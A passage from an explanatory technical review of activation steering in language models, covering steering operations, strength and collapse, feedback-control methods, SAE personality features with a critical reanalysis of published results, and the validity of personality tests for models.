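Removal is the same operation with *c* = 0. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) proved in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this formula makes the smallest change that reaches the chosen value. Here the change has length 8, whereas bringing the component to −6 by lowering only the first number would require lowering it by 13.3.

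Clamping fixes the activation value of an SAE feature instead of the component. If the encoder gives the feature a value *f* and its direction is *d*, clamping it to *c* gives

$$h' = h + (c - f)\,d$$

The rest of the activation doesn't change, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The encoder's value can differ from the component. If *d* equals *v* and the encoder outputs 1.5, clamping to 4.5 adds 3 and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component is 5. Templeton and colleagues clamped features in this way. Zhang and colleagues skipped the encoder, so their method is a form of addition. If a feature is already at its maximum, clamping it to five times that level adds four times the maximum, while their method adds five times the maximum.

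The operations differ most in how they treat two inputs that start at different levels. Let a second activation be *k* = (3, 4), with a component of 5:

| Operation | *h* becomes | Component | *k* becomes | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Add 3 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | (4.8, 6.4) | 8 |
| Remove | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Set to −6 | (−2.8, −5.4) | −6 | (−3.6, −4.8) | −6 |

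Addition preserves the difference of 3 between the inputs, while removal and setting erase it. If *v* stood for formality, addition would make both texts more formal, and the second would still be more formal than the first. Setting would make both equally formal, which is useful for a uniform register but loses any information in the model about how formal each text originally was.

Multiplication makes such differences larger. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) changes selected numbers in the activation in proportion to their current values. Raising the first number by half turns *h* into (3, 1) and *k* into (4.5, 4), so the gap between their first numbers grows from 1 to 1.5. This adapts the size of the change to each input, but a number that is currently zero stays zero.

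### Layers, tokens and units

The best layer depends on the model. When Raj scanned four models for seven behaviours, the best layers were between 35% and 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. The total strength also depends on how many layers are steered. Adding 0.5*v* at each of 32 layers adds a total of 16*v* to the residual stream, unless later layers counteract it.

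Researchers also differ in which tokens they steer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) steered every token of the prompt. Skifstad and colleagues steered only the latest token, at every layer, and repeated this for each new token. Prefix Steering, the method in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steers only the first few positions, and in its shortest form only the last token of the prompt. Even this can affect the whole reply, because attention carries the effect of the steered activation to later tokens.

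Steering coefficients have no common unit. Zhang and colleagues' +5 is a multiple of an SAE feature's maximum activation, while their +2 for CAA is a multiple of a difference of means. In their pilot on individualism, they used coefficients of −20 and +20. Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to 200 with a difference of means, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering grids included coefficients up to 1,000.

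The number alone therefore does not tell us which push is stronger. Suppose one study stores the example direction as (3, 4), which has length 5, and another stores it as (0.6, 0.8). A coefficient of +2 in the first study moves the activation by 10, while +5 in the second moves it by 5. The size of the model's own activations matters too, and Raj accounts for it with a relative dose:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v\rVert}{r}$$

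Here *r* is the average length of unsteered activations at the layer. A push of length 3 is a relative dose of 0.1 where the average length is 30, and 0.01 where it is 300. The relative dose makes the sizes of pushes comparable across layers and models, but Luo and colleagues' audit showed that it does not make their effects comparable.

### From no effect to collapse

As the coefficient grows, steering typically has no visible effect at first, then a useful one, and finally makes the text repetitive or meaningless. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this pattern for a simplified model that has learned its training probabilities perfectly. Their definitions imply that steering reweights every possible next token *z*:

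$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

*M(z)* is the average log probability of the token in contexts that express the concept, minus its average in contexts that do not. An invented example with a direction for joy shows what follows. Let "the" have *M* = 0, "glad" *M* = 1 and "ecstatic" *M* = 2:

| Coefficient | "the" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
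| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

At low strengths, joyful words remain too rare to change most sampled sentences. At a strength of around 2, the model can write various joyful words as well as ordinary ones. By 6, it would write "ecstatic" almost every time. The probability of "glad" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this happens to most tokens in their model, while the probabilities of the few tokens with the highest *M* keep rising.

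Another cause of collapse in real transformers is that each layer normalises the activation before using it. In the two-dimensional example, adding 3*v* and scaling the results to length one gives (0.75, 0.67) for *h* and (0.60, 0.80) for *k*, which are still distinct. After adding 3,000*v*, both are (0.60, 0.80) to two decimal places. Addition preserves the difference of 3, but that difference is negligible next to a component of 3,000. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in the limit of large steering strength, the model's next-token probabilities depend only on the steering direction, not on the prompt.

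They also calculated the cost of weak steering. Near zero, the rise in cross-entropy, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token, is proportional to the square of the coefficient:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}\;\alpha^2$$

Halving the coefficient cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter, so a weak push adds very little. The theory behind this unrealistically treats concepts as separate groups of words, but experiments with twelve concepts on eleven language models mostly agreed with it. Cross-entropy on a million tokens was lowest around zero strength, rose in both directions, and levelled off at high strengths. The share of replies that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where a punctuation mark became the most likely token.

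Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength by first finding the point where the text clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

### The normal region of activations

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., ACL 2026) explains the loss of quality geometrically. The paper assumes that a model's activations normally stay in or near a limited region, the activation manifold, and that the later layers have learned to process only activations from there. Steering moves an activation along a straight line, which strengthens the concept, but a long enough push takes the activation out of the region, where the later layers handle it badly.

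To measure the two effects separately, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. With *P*<sub>+</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub> as the model's probabilities of writing each answer, they define

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose steering changes the two probabilities from 3% and 1% to 1.8% and 0.2%. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, while utility falls from −3.18 to −3.89. The positive review becomes more likely relative to the other, but the model is less likely to write either one. Utility is a narrow measure of usefulness, because it would also fall if the model wrote a different but equally good review.

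Their formula for the trade-off uses a validity factor *D*, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the activation leaves the region:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m-m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

$$\text{preference} = (s\,m + \beta_1)\,D(m) + b_1, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_2\,D(m) + b_2$$

Here *m* is the coefficient and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the point where the line meets the region. *L* and *p* control how quickly validity falls, and *s* is the strength of the push towards the concept. The remaining letters are constants. With *m*<sub>0</sub> = 0, *L* = 16, *p* = 1, *s* = 1 and the preference constants at zero, coefficients of 2, 4 and 8 give validities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preferences of 1.6, 2.0 and 1.6. Beyond 4, stronger steering makes the text less useful and weakens the concept's presence in it.

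Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on data about psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. They fit about as well for fine-tuned weights, whose effect can also be scaled up and down, so the trade-off is not limited to steering vectors.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems. *D* has separate parameters for positive and negative coefficients, so fitting each preference curve takes nine parameters, and many formulas with that many would fit a smooth curve. The fit also uses only coefficients and output probabilities, so the distance from the region is inferred rather than measured.

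Xu and colleagues also trained steering vectors to raise preference while preserving utility. On the ten AxBench concepts, their vector for Gemma scored 1.65 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, compared with 1.06 for a difference-of-means vector and 1.56 for an earlier training method. The test used only 80 prompts, and training a vector to preserve good answers might help even if the geometric account were wrong.

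### Frontiers between behaviour and capability

If the account is right, a model should lose more capability as the push grows relative to its normal activations. Raj's study of CAA, published in November 2026, provides a test on data that played no part in the theory. For each model, behaviour and steering direction, he looked for the coefficient with the largest effect whose cost stayed within a budget:

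$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_\alpha\ \text{gain}(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k\ \mathrm{LCB}_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

LCB<sub>k</sub> is the lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy on benchmark *k*, and *ε* is the budget. The benchmarks were MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). The shares of settings that carried over to new data, given earlier for two of the budgets, come from these counts:

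| Budget | Usable settings found, out of 56 | Settings that held on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new data, so nearly all the failures were losses of capability. Some of these apparent losses may be sampling noise. If steering changed 5% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the measured change would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The lower bound on the change would then be about one point below zero, even with no true loss.

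At the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, rose by 6.6% on average. The increase tended to be larger at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82), which is the best support for the geometric account.

Other results are harder to explain with a single validity factor. The same settings stayed within the 3-point limit on the other benchmarks but lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10.2 points. With only 64 problems, the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases. Still, a drop that large suggests that some abilities fail much sooner than others, so each task would need its own utility curve.

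Control over free text also failed before general capability collapsed. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved in the intended order. The other behaviours may not have done so because a direction taken from multiple-choice answers only partly matches the behaviour in free text. This is more likely than the fall in preference that Xu and colleagues' formula allows at high strengths, because these settings had been chosen to keep most of the model's accuracy. A few settings did reach the stage of collapse. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. A setting therefore needs testing on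 the kind of text it will produce, even though 29 features in one Claude model shared a usable range of strengths.

### Adjusting the strength as the model writes

A fixed coefficient can be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another, so several methods calculate it from the current activation. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, borrowed an approach from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a changing system within limits. They trained a linear probe at every layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic, then chose a limit *p*. If the estimate for an activation *x* exceeds the limit, their method, LiSeCo, adds

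$$\theta = \frac{\log\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right) - w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

where *w* points from toxic to non-toxic text. Otherwise it adds nothing. If *w* is the example direction (0.6, 0.8), the estimate for *h* is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. A limit of 10% requires a component of log 9, about 2.20, so the method adds 0.20*w* and *h* becomes (2.12, 1.16). The estimate for *k* is 0.7%, so *k* stays as it is. Activations over the limit all end up exactly on it, and the others keep their differences.

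The method guarantees that, after the intervention, the probe's estimate at each layer is no higher than *p*. It does not guarantee that the text is rarely toxic. That conclusion requires assuming that toxicity has a linear direction at every layer, that the probe has found it, and that the probe remains accurate on new text. The method finds the smallest change for each layer separately, which may not be the smallest for the whole model.

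The method's success in the experiments depended heavily on the probe. The probes classified 86 to 90% of held-out comments correctly. Toxicity fell as Cheng and colleagues lowered *p*, and the text stayed natural. Adding a fixed vector instead could reduce the text to one repeated fragment. With their method, though, the share of replies that a separate classifier rated toxic stayed below *p* only in Mistral. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and that classifier's was 0.38 in Mistral, 0.20 in Llama and about zero in Pythia. The guarantee held in all three models, but in Pythia it was little indication of how toxic the text was.

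Later methods also use the smallest sufficient push, but with different targets. *PIXEL* (2025) calculates, for each token position, the smallest push that raises the activation's cosine similarity with the direction to a threshold. For *h*, which starts at 0.89, reaching 0.95 takes a push of 1.04 and reaching 0.99 takes 5.02. *RAPTOR* (2026) pushes until a probe's predicted probability reaches 0.9999, and can skip layers where the probe is unreliable. In the example, that target requires a component of 9.21 and a push of 7.21, more than three times the length of *h*. If Xu and colleagues are right about the normal region, setting a target this close to certainty risks pushing the activation outside that region.

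Other methods change the steering strength from one token to the next. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes Dynamic Activation Composition, which compares the likely next tokens with and without strong trial steering and steers weakly when the two sets barely differ. Other schedules reduce the strength as the reply gets longer, since the text already written helps maintain the style.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied control theory across layers. They showed that adding or removing a direction works like proportional control, which corrects by a multiple of the current error and leaves a lasting error if something keeps disturbing the system. They added an integral term, which accumulates past errors, and a derivative term, which damps sudden changes. In Qwen2.5-3B, the proportional version left part of the original gap between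 the two groups' mean activations, while the full controller brought it close to zero.

Skifstad and colleagues object that Nguyen and colleagues calculate the corrections in advance, so the controller does not respond to the text the model is actually writing. Their own method, A-LQR, measures the component at every layer and adds

$$u = (\beta^* - v\cdot z)\,K v$$

where *z* is the current activation and *β*\* the target component. The matrix *K*, which they compute beforehand, accounts for how later layers will transform the push. They prove a bound on the distance between the component and its target, provided that each layer acts almost linearly on small changes and that errors shrink from layer to layer. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, the bound applies to activations and not to text. The assumption of linearity also looks weakest in the middle of the model. On a scale where 1 means that a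 layer transforms small changes alike on different inputs, early and late layers scored about 0.8, but middle layers only about 0.5, even for related prompts. Raj found most of his best steering layers near the middle.

A-LQR nevertheless reduced toxicity further than its rivals in these two models. S-PID is a simpler feedback controller that Skifstad and colleagues gave the same target:

| Model | Method | Toxic replies | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
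|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.16% | 54.5% | 8.95 |
| | Nguyen and colleagues' controller | 0.86% | 54.0% | 8.20 |
| | S-PID | 0.80% | 53.2% | 11.68 |
| | A-LQR | 0.18% | 53.6% | 12.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 5.14% | 66.0% | 6.74 |
| | Nguyen and colleagues' controller | 0.70% | 66.8% | 7.59 |
| | S-PID | 0.66% | 65.8% | 8.10 |
| | A-LQR | 0.12% | 67.1% | 8.35 |

Perplexity rose by 37% in Gemma and 24% in Llama, although Skifstad and colleagues describe these increases as minimal. Choosing the strength adaptively therefore improves the trade-off but does not remove it. When the target was truthfulness instead, A-LQR also lowered the MMLU accuracy of Qwen2.5 32B from 82.8% to 75.4%, a 7.4-point loss that would have exceeded even Raj's 5-point limit.

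## Personality traits as a test case

The main evidence for functional knobs comes from one experiment with the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality. They are openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (self-discipline and planning), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (cooperation and compassion) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Zhang and colleagues chose one SAE feature for each trait in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and steered the model at +5 and −5. They used a personality questionnaire to measure whether the trait changed, and a social skills test to measure whether related abilities changed with it.

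### Trait scores

The questionnaire was TRAIT, which Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* They took 71 statements from questionnaires for people, such as "I'm outgoing and sociable", and used GPT-4 to turn them into 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. In one, a person who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four options are extraverted, such as keeping the walks social, and two are introverted, such as walking alone. The score for a trait is

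$$\text{trait score} = \frac{\text{answers that pick a high-trait option}}{\text{valid answers}}$$

An answer is invalid if the model ignores the instructions or writes nonsense. The questions ask for advice, so the score measures what the model recommends, which may differ from how outgoing its own writing sounds.

Zhang and colleagues compared their features with CAA at coefficients of ±2 and with Personality Prompting (P²), which asks for the personality in the prompt. In this table, the first number in each pair is the score when the method pushed towards the trait, and the second is the score when it pushed away:

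| Trait | No steering | SAE feature | CAA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 70.5% | 78.5 / 62.8% | 80.7 / 42.2% | 75.8 / 61.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0% | 90.4 / 82.9% | 71.5 / 76.3% | 86.1 / 82.2% |
| Extraversion | 44.6% | 66.1 / 39.7% | 29.5 / 14.3% | 57.2 / 21.5% |
| Neuroticism | 21.2% | 44.1 / 10.2% | 92.9 / 12.7% | 22.1 / 12.6% |
| Openness | 52.1% | 54.4 / 51.6% | 61.4 / 35.2% | 61.6 / 40.3% |

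The shares of valid answers were:

| Trait | No steering | SAE feature | CAA | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 96.0% | 94.2 / 99.4% | 99.3 / 98.7% | 98.9 / 96.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 95.8% | 96.1 / 98.5% | 93.0 / 80.0% | 98.5 / 97.6% |
| Extraversion | 97.7% | 98.5 / 97.2% | 92.4 / 86.2% | 98.7 / 98.3% |
| Neuroticism | 95.9% | 96.1 / 94.4% | 14.1 / 28.3% | 96.9 / 98.3% |
| Openness | 95.9% | 95.1 / 94.7% | 93.8 / 97.1% | 96.9 / 99.0% |

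The SAE features did best on neuroticism. They roughly doubled the score in one direction and halved it in the other, with about 95% of answers still valid, while CAA left the model almost unable to answer. Only the SAE features moved all five scores to the intended side of the baseline while keeping at least 94% of answers valid. CAA lowered conscientiousness and extraversion whether it was used to raise or lower them, and prompting failed to raise conscientiousness.

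Part of the rise in neuroticism may have occurred because steering made the model answer less carefully. Half the options in every question are high-trait, so a model that answered at random would score 50% on any trait, and less careful answers would pull a score of 21% up towards that level. This can't explain the fall to 10%, or the rise in extraversion from below 50% to well above it.

On openness, the SAE feature did almost nothing. The published percentages fit 1,000 questions per trait, so we can estimate the uncertainty. If the answers are independent, the gap between +5 and −5 has a standard error of

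$$\sqrt{\frac{0.544\times0.456}{951}+\frac{0.516\times0.484}{947}} \approx 0.023$$

The measured gap is 0.027, which could easily be due to chance. CAA and prompting produced gaps of 26 and 21 points on the same trait. CAA also moved agreeableness more than twice as far as the SAE feature did, with 99% of answers valid.

Zhang and colleagues discuss their scores only in comparison with CAA, but their method compares less favorably with prompting. The gap between the high and low settings, averaged over the five traits, was 17.2 points for the SAE features and 17.1 for prompting. Prompting had a wider range on extraversion and openness, the SAE features on neuroticism and conscientiousness, and the two were nearly equal on agreeableness. These results give little reason to work with the model's internals if the only goal is a more outgoing assistant.

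### The strength of CAA

The comparison with CAA was probably unfair to CAA. Zhang and colleagues report that they checked their own method's coefficient of ±5 in ablation experiments, but they took the ±2 for CAA from earlier work. They also applied each CAA vector at whichever layer contained their SAE feature. They had chosen the SAE features through a search that checked their effect on the output, but they used one CAA vector per trait with no such selection.

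The same coefficient of ±2 also pushes some traits harder than others, because the CAA vectors differ in length. Zhang and colleagues give an example of CAA failing on neuroticism. When asked whether to text someone an apology, the model replied "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" and repeated it more than 20 times. The reply is useless as an answer but clearly neurotic, which suggests that the direction was roughly right and the push too strong. If so, a smaller coefficient might have raised neuroticism and kept the answers valid.

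Leaving out invalid answers also makes the CAA score for neuroticism look far more impressive than it is. In counts out of 1,000 questions, the scores without steering and with CAA at +2 are

$$\frac{203}{959} = 21.2\%, \qquad \frac{131}{141} = 92.9\%$$

The score more than quadrupled while the number of neurotic answers fell from 203 to 131. A fairer test would choose the layer and coefficient separately for each trait, as Raj did for other behaviours, and require every method to keep, say, 95% of answers valid. The SAE features might still do better in such a test. On extraversion, CAA lowered the score in both directions with most answers valid, and it is unclear whether a smaller coefficient would have prevented this.

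### Functional faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues' larger claim is functional faithfulness, meaning that steering a trait should also shift related behaviours. For instance, an agreeable person should be better at handling anger, and a neurotic person worse at keeping to a plan. A feature that produced this pattern would do more than make the model use certain words.

To look for the pattern, they used questions from *SocialEval*, a benchmark of social intelligence. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories for it and drew 2,493 questions from them, covering 32 abilities. In the example for anger management, the main character suspects a man of murdering their sister. The model must choose which of four lines shows the character managing their anger. In one, the character decides to report the man to the police, and in another they vow revenge.

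These questions test whether the model recognises anger management. An irritable person could answer them correctly, so a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had become calmer. In another part of SocialEval, the model plays the main character and picks lines to reach a goal. This part is closer to testing behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues used only the recognition questions.

Chen and colleagues call several of the changes significant but report no significance tests. They give only percentages, from which the number of questions for each ability can be estimated. The scores for artistic skill were 46.15%, 61.54% and 76.92%, which correspond to 6, 8 and 10 correct answers out of 13, so two more correct answers raise the score by 15 points. Organisational skill had about 11 questions and abstract thinking about 15, while the capacity for trust had more than 100. They list the uneven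 coverage of the abilities as a limitation.

A selection of the results shows how mixed they are:

| Feature | Ability | Questions (estimate) | −5 | 0 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 34 | 29.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Agreeableness | Ethical competence | 71 | 43.7% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Agreeableness | Detail management | 54 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 58 | 44.6% | 57.1% | 61.8% |
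| Extraversion | Conversational skill | 59 | 59.3% | 58.6% | 54.4% |
| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 71 | 62.9% | 46.5% | 35.7% |
| Neuroticism | Social warmth | 84 | 47.0% | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Neuroticism | Capacity for trust | 111 | 62.7% | 61.3% | 46.3% |
| Openness | Creative skill | 30 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Zhang and colleagues write that agreeableness improved anger management, ethical competence and social warmth. Steering at +5 left the scores for anger management and ethical competence unchanged and raised social warmth from 50.0% to 50.6%, a difference of less than one question. The other seven abilities they list for agreeableness all fell. Turning agreeableness down lowered anger management from about 17 correct answers to 10, but with so few questions, that drop falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for significance.

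The paper's account of neuroticism has a similar problem. It lists anger management and organisational skill among the significant declines, yet neither score changed between 0 and +5. Both were higher at −5, so the decline appears only if one compares the two extremes. Social warmth rose with neuroticism, which one would not obviously predict from psychology. The paper suggests that neuroticism may make the model's output more emotionally expressive. That could be true when a model writes freely, but it does not explain why a model would get better at choosing the warm line from four options.

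Other changes matched expectations. Neuroticism lowered the capacity for trust by 15 points on one of the larger sets of questions, and conscientiousness moved responsibility management in the expected direction at both positive and negative settings. These examples alone don't show whether such agreement is common enough to count as a pattern.

The tables contain 62 results, out of a possible 160 for 32 abilities and five features. In every one of the 62, the score either keeps rising or keeps falling from −5 through 0 to +5, apart from ties. That looks orderly, but three scores can come in six orders, and two of the six are steadily rising or steadily falling. If steering had shuffled the scores at random, the expected number of orderly results would be

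$$160 \times \frac{2}{6} \approx 53$$

and ties would add some more. Zhang and colleagues describe the tables as characteristic results and mention a few other gains in the text, so the full number may be somewhat higher than 62. Still, anyone who searched 160 random results for orderly ones would find nearly as many. Publishing all 160, with the same test for random directions of matched strength, would settle much of this.

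Turning extraversion from −5 to +5 cut ethical competence from about 44 correct answers out of 70 to 25. This is the clearest single change, though Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this wide in fewer than one comparison in 1,000. The extraversion feature therefore very likely affects the model's grasp of ethical conduct, an effect that is hard to predict from the psychology of extraversion. Conversational skill, which extraversion should improve, fell slightly.

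The openness results also weaken the claim. Zhang and colleagues report pronounced improvements at +5, most notably in creative skill, but the creative score at +5 was the same as the baseline and only one question better than at −5. The same feature had barely changed the openness score on TRAIT, so even if some of the abilities in its table did change, greater openness is very unlikely to be the reason.

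### A feature that fires on full stops

The conscientiousness feature gives the most consistent results. All 11 abilities in its table rose at +5 and fell at −5, although several of the rises were tiny. It fires mainly on full stops, however, so it is unclear what it represents.

In the paraphrased data, the feature fired on 349 of the 500 conscientious sentences and only 20 of the 500 others. Sentences in both groups end in full stops, so the feature must respond to something the conscientious sentences share besides punctuation.

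The contrast between the paired sentences may be broader than conscientiousness. In one pair, the high scorer carefully organises the work to meet a deadline, while the low scorer procrastinates and dismisses its urgency. The sentences differ in conscientiousness, but also in whether the behaviour is admirable. A feature for good conduct in general would separate the pairs just as well. It would also explain why turning up the feature improved ethical competence by 15 points and helped with trust, optimism and teamwork.

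The extraversion feature fires on words that suggest its trait, but the conscientiousness feature fires on full stops, which don't suggest any trait. The label "conscientiousness" comes entirely from the sentences the researchers chose, so it should be tested on sentences that separate the two explanations, such as one about a person whose rigid planning ruins a holiday. The label would be more credible if the feature fired on that sentence.

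Zhang and colleagues conclude that their features are largely interpretable and represent one concept each. For this feature, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it separates two sets of sentences and changes the output in a useful direction. That is enough for getting more diligent advice from the model, but not for bias analysis.

### Whether personality tests are valid for models

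These results all assume that a personality test measures something meaningful in a language model. A psychological test must be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists establish both on a representative sample of the population that will take the test. Language models do not belong to that population. A question that separates outgoing people from shy ones might separate models by something else, such as how their developers trained them to give advice.

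Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the dispute, citing Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, who challenged the validity of personality tests for language models in 2025, and Serapio-García and colleagues, who defended adapting psychological methods to these models. Some of the disagreement concerns model size. *MindShift* (2025) notes that earlier studies found the tests reliable and valid for large models such as GPT-4, but that others doubted whether this holds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues steered a model with 8 billion. *MindShift* responds that small models keep improving and that researchers should check each test on each model.

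Later results partly support that reply. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) examined two generations each of GPT and Llama models. All four models passed on discriminant validity, which requires measures of different concepts to stay distinct, and on how well their answers predicted other answers. Llama 2 failed on convergent validity, which requires questions about the same concept to agree, and the newer generation did better in both families. Some models can therefore probably pass such checks, but the results do not show that a steered model still would. Validation is supposed to establish how the questions relate to the rest of the model, and steering changes that relation.

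Lee, Lim and colleagues designed TRAIT to avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires for people, and they measured how far they succeeded. The figures are averages over eight models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Measure | Big Five Inventory (made for people) | TRAIT, Big Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when answering freely | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Answers that changed with a new prompt template | 37.2% | 31.6% |
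| Answers that changed with the order of options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Answers that changed with rewording | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Scores that moved as a personality prompt intended | 45.0% | 77.5% |

TRAIT is clearly better than a human questionnaire for this purpose, though no more robust to rewording. A third of the answers still changed when the high and low options were swapped. Such changes can cancel out in a score over 1,000 questions, but they would not if a model favoured certain positions and steering altered that preference. Answer letters cause the same problem for CAA. Repeating the steered runs with the options reversed would detect it.

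The models' answers also depend heavily on the situation. TRAIT places each description of a trait in five scenarios. For more than half of the agreeableness and extraversion descriptions, the models answered one way in two scenarios and the other way in three. Lee, Lim and colleagues compare this with people, who also behave differently in different settings. They treat personality as a pattern in behaviour and language and make no claim about an inner cause, so a model can have a personality in their sense without having feelings or a self.

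That definition is enough for the trait scores. If +5 makes the model recommend sociable choices more often, a user can observe the change and decide whether it is useful, regardless of what psychologists would call it. Functional faithfulness requires more than that definition because it compares the model with findings about people. An association between conscientiousness and responsibility in people is relevant to a model only if "conscientiousness" means roughly the same thing in both. Two psychologists who reviewed 200 TRAIT questions identified the high and low options correctly 97.5% of the time, so the options express the traits to human readers. It remains unsettled whether the model chooses those options for reasons comparable to people's.

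### Individualism and collectivism

To test whether the method works outside personality, Zhang and colleagues ran a small pilot on cultural values. For each of 16 statements from a psychological scale of individualism and collectivism, they had a language model write 20 situations, each with an individualist and a collectivist reaction, which gave 320 pairs. They then searched for features as before, requiring a difference of more than 64 sentences between the two sides, and checked the candidates with a single question.

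They report that many features could steer the model and show two of them, from layers 8 and 22. Asked whether independence or interdependence matters more, the unsteered model answered that both are crucial but that interdependence is more important. With either feature at +20, the model favoured independence and self-reliance. At −20, it favoured interdependence and did not say that both matter.

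The change at +20 is a real reversal of opinion. The evidence for control in the other direction is weaker, because the unsteered model's answer already leaned towards interdependence and could not shift much further. A question on which the unsteered model favoured independence would have tested this better. The pilot also has no scores, no count of invalid answers and no comparison with CAA or prompting, so it shows little more than that the search can find promising features for another subject.

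### Other work on steering personality

Other groups have mostly used plain directions instead of SAE features. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues published Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are directions for monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes these vectors as extending earlier work on personality to behaviours such as sycophancy. Because the method resembles CAA, a fair comparison between CAA and SAE features would also help researchers judge persona vectors.

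Narrow behaviours of this kind seem to be easier to steer than whole personalities. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering increased hallucination and sycophancy more effectively than prompting did. Specific style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking also responded strongly, but steering towards complete identities worked less well. The Big Five traits lie between these cases. Extraversion, for example, covers warmth, assertiveness, energy and several other tendencies, so a direction might capture one and miss the others.

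*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the same five traits are easier to detect than to control. The study averaged over many questionnaire items and characters to obtain one direction per trait. These directions worked well as probes, but their effect as steering vectors depended strongly on the context. One likely reason is that averaging produces a typical extravert, whose exact mixture of behaviours fits no particular situation. The study recommends trying directions for individual questionnaire items, or spaces with several dimensions, and describes fine-tuning as more reliable for now.

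The five directions may also be hard to use separately. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* cites a 2026 study by Bhandari and colleagues that found the steering directions for the Big Five to be geometrically dependent, so steering one trait may shift another. Some researchers try to avoid this by making the directions perpendicular before combining them. The Jungian study instead extracts a separate direction for each combination of characteristics and measures how much of it the single directions explain. Researchers could easily test Zhang and colleagues' features for the same problem by steering one trait and giving the model the questions for all five.

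*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that explicit descriptions of personality in the prompt consistently overrode the steering vectors. If a developer steered an assistant to be outgoing and a user asked it to play a shy character, the user's description would probably win. A setting that works on neutral questions may therefore have no effect in a conversation that already establishes a personality.

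## Measuring how far decisions depend on gender and race

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applicants needs to know whether the model's verdicts depend on gender. The ordinary test presents each application twice, once with the word "male" and once with "female", and compares the average results:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \Phi_A - \Phi_B$$

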